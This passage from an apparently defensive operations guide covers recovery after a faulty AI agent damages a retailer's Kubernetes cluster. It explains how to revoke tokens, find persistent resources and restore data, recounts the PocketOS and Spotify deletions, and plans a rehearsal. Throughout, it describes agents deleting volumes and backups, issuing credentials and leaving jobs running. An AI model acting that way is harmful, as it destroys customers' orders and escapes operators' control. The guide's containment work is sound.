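| Token that someone requested separately | One hour by default | Delete the object that it depends on, or re-create the service account |
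| Token stored in a Secret | No expiry | Delete the Secret |
| Client certificate | Fixed when issued, sometimes years | Replace the authority's keys, or remove the user's permissions |

Some outside systems check a token's signature without querying the API server, so they may accept the token until it expires, even after someone has deleted the pod.

An agent with a broad role may also have issued tokens for other accounts. Detection.FYI's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* suggests searching the audit log for the `issued-credential-id` annotation, which marks each new token. The engineer should also look for roles, pods and scheduled jobs that the agent created, because they keep working after the agent stops. The checkout agent can't create any of these, so any such entry would mean its permissions are wrong.

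### Restoring configuration and restoring data

The engineer should save the evidence and take snapshots of any surviving volumes before repairing anything, because a hasty repair can destroy data. InfluxData's engineers stopped their revert for that reason.

The retailer can rebuild the checkout Deployment from its release files in minutes, but those files don't contain any orders. If the agent deleted a database's volume claim, reinstalling creates a new claim with an empty volume. The pods may then start normally, pass the health check and accept new orders into an empty database. The retailer would later have to merge the restored orders with the new ones by hand, so it should restore the data before letting customers back in.

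Some configuration, such as Secrets and changes someone made with kubectl, isn't in Git either. A backup of etcd, the database where the API server stores its objects, includes both. It also includes volume claims, but not the data on the disks behind them.

### Backups that the agent cannot delete

At PocketOS, the backups disappeared from the company's account together with the volume. Kubernetes snapshots can be lost in the same way. A VolumeSnapshot object belongs to a namespace, so deleting the `shop` namespace deletes the object too. If its deletion policy is `Delete`, the storage system then destroys the snapshot itself.

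Velero, a common backup program for Kubernetes, runs in the cluster and needs a credential for the storage that holds its backups. An agent that can read Secrets in Velero's namespace could use that credential to delete the backups.

The backups should therefore be in a separate cloud account, in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. Google Cloud describes a different use for this kind of write-once storage, which is to prevent anyone in the cluster from altering inventories of AI software. The backup account could also store audit logs this way.

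The time between backups determines how much data the retailer can lose. If checkout takes two orders a minute, restoring an hourly backup could lose up to 120 orders.

### How Spotify survived deleting its clusters

Spotify accidentally deleted most of its production clusters twice, with no AI involved, and users barely noticed. Spotify engineer David Xia described the incidents at the KubeCon conference in 2019, and iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — deleting every cluster, twice (Spotify, 2019)* summarizes them.

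Spotify was moving thousands of services to Google's managed Kubernetes service. By late 2018, 50 teams ran hundreds of services there, some of them critical. Three things limited the damage:

- The services still existed on the old platform, which could take over.
- The company had several similar clusters, and none was the only home of any service.
- The service definitions and release pipelines were outside the clusters, so engineers could rebuild what they had lost.

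Still having the old platform was partly luck, because it was there only while the migration lasted. A company that has finished such a move, or that runs a single cluster, would be down until it had rebuilt everything. The case also provides more evidence about restoring configuration than about restoring data.

According to iximiuz Labs, the second deletion came from automation that Spotify was introducing to prevent another accident like the first. The retailer's stop script could cause an accident too, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it. Spotify later defined its clusters in Terraform so that engineers reviewed changes to them. It also began practising restores from backups and split its services across many more clusters.

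### A rehearsal on a test cluster

The retailer can test its preparations by deliberately damaging a test cluster. The cluster should have the same roles, policies and alerts as production, with invented orders. In KubeFM's *AI Agents Need Audit Trails*, the engineer John McBride suggests trying agents' changes on kind, a tool that runs small clusters on one computer. A kind cluster is enough to test permissions and the stop script, but a realistic test of restoring volumes needs the same storage system as production.

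1. A script takes the agent's place, so that every rehearsal causes the same damage. It saves copies of the tokens it can reach and requests an unnecessary rollback. It then deletes the order database's volume claim with an administrator's credential, as if the agent had found one.
2. The engineer on call, who doesn't know when the rehearsal will start, responds to the usual alerts.
3. The script keeps trying each saved credential until the API server refuses it.
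4. The engineer restores checkout's configuration and then its data.
5. A colleague who saw none of this uses the records to work out what changed, which run requested it and which credential it used. The retailer compares the answer with the script's own log.

| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first harmful change reaches the API server | An alert reaches a person |
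| Stopping | The alert reaches a person | The API server refuses the last saved credential |
| Restoring configuration | The engineer starts the restore | The right version runs with the right settings |
| Restoring data | The engineer starts the restore | The orders from the latest backup are back and new test orders succeed |

A faulty agent can keep making changes until it is detected and stopped. If that takes 90 minutes, an agent limited to one change an hour can make two changes, while an agent with plain kubectl could make hundreds.

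The retailer should also count the test orders it couldn't recover and compare the restore time with the longest checkout outage it can tolerate. At least one rehearsal should take place at night, when the engineer on call is asleep.
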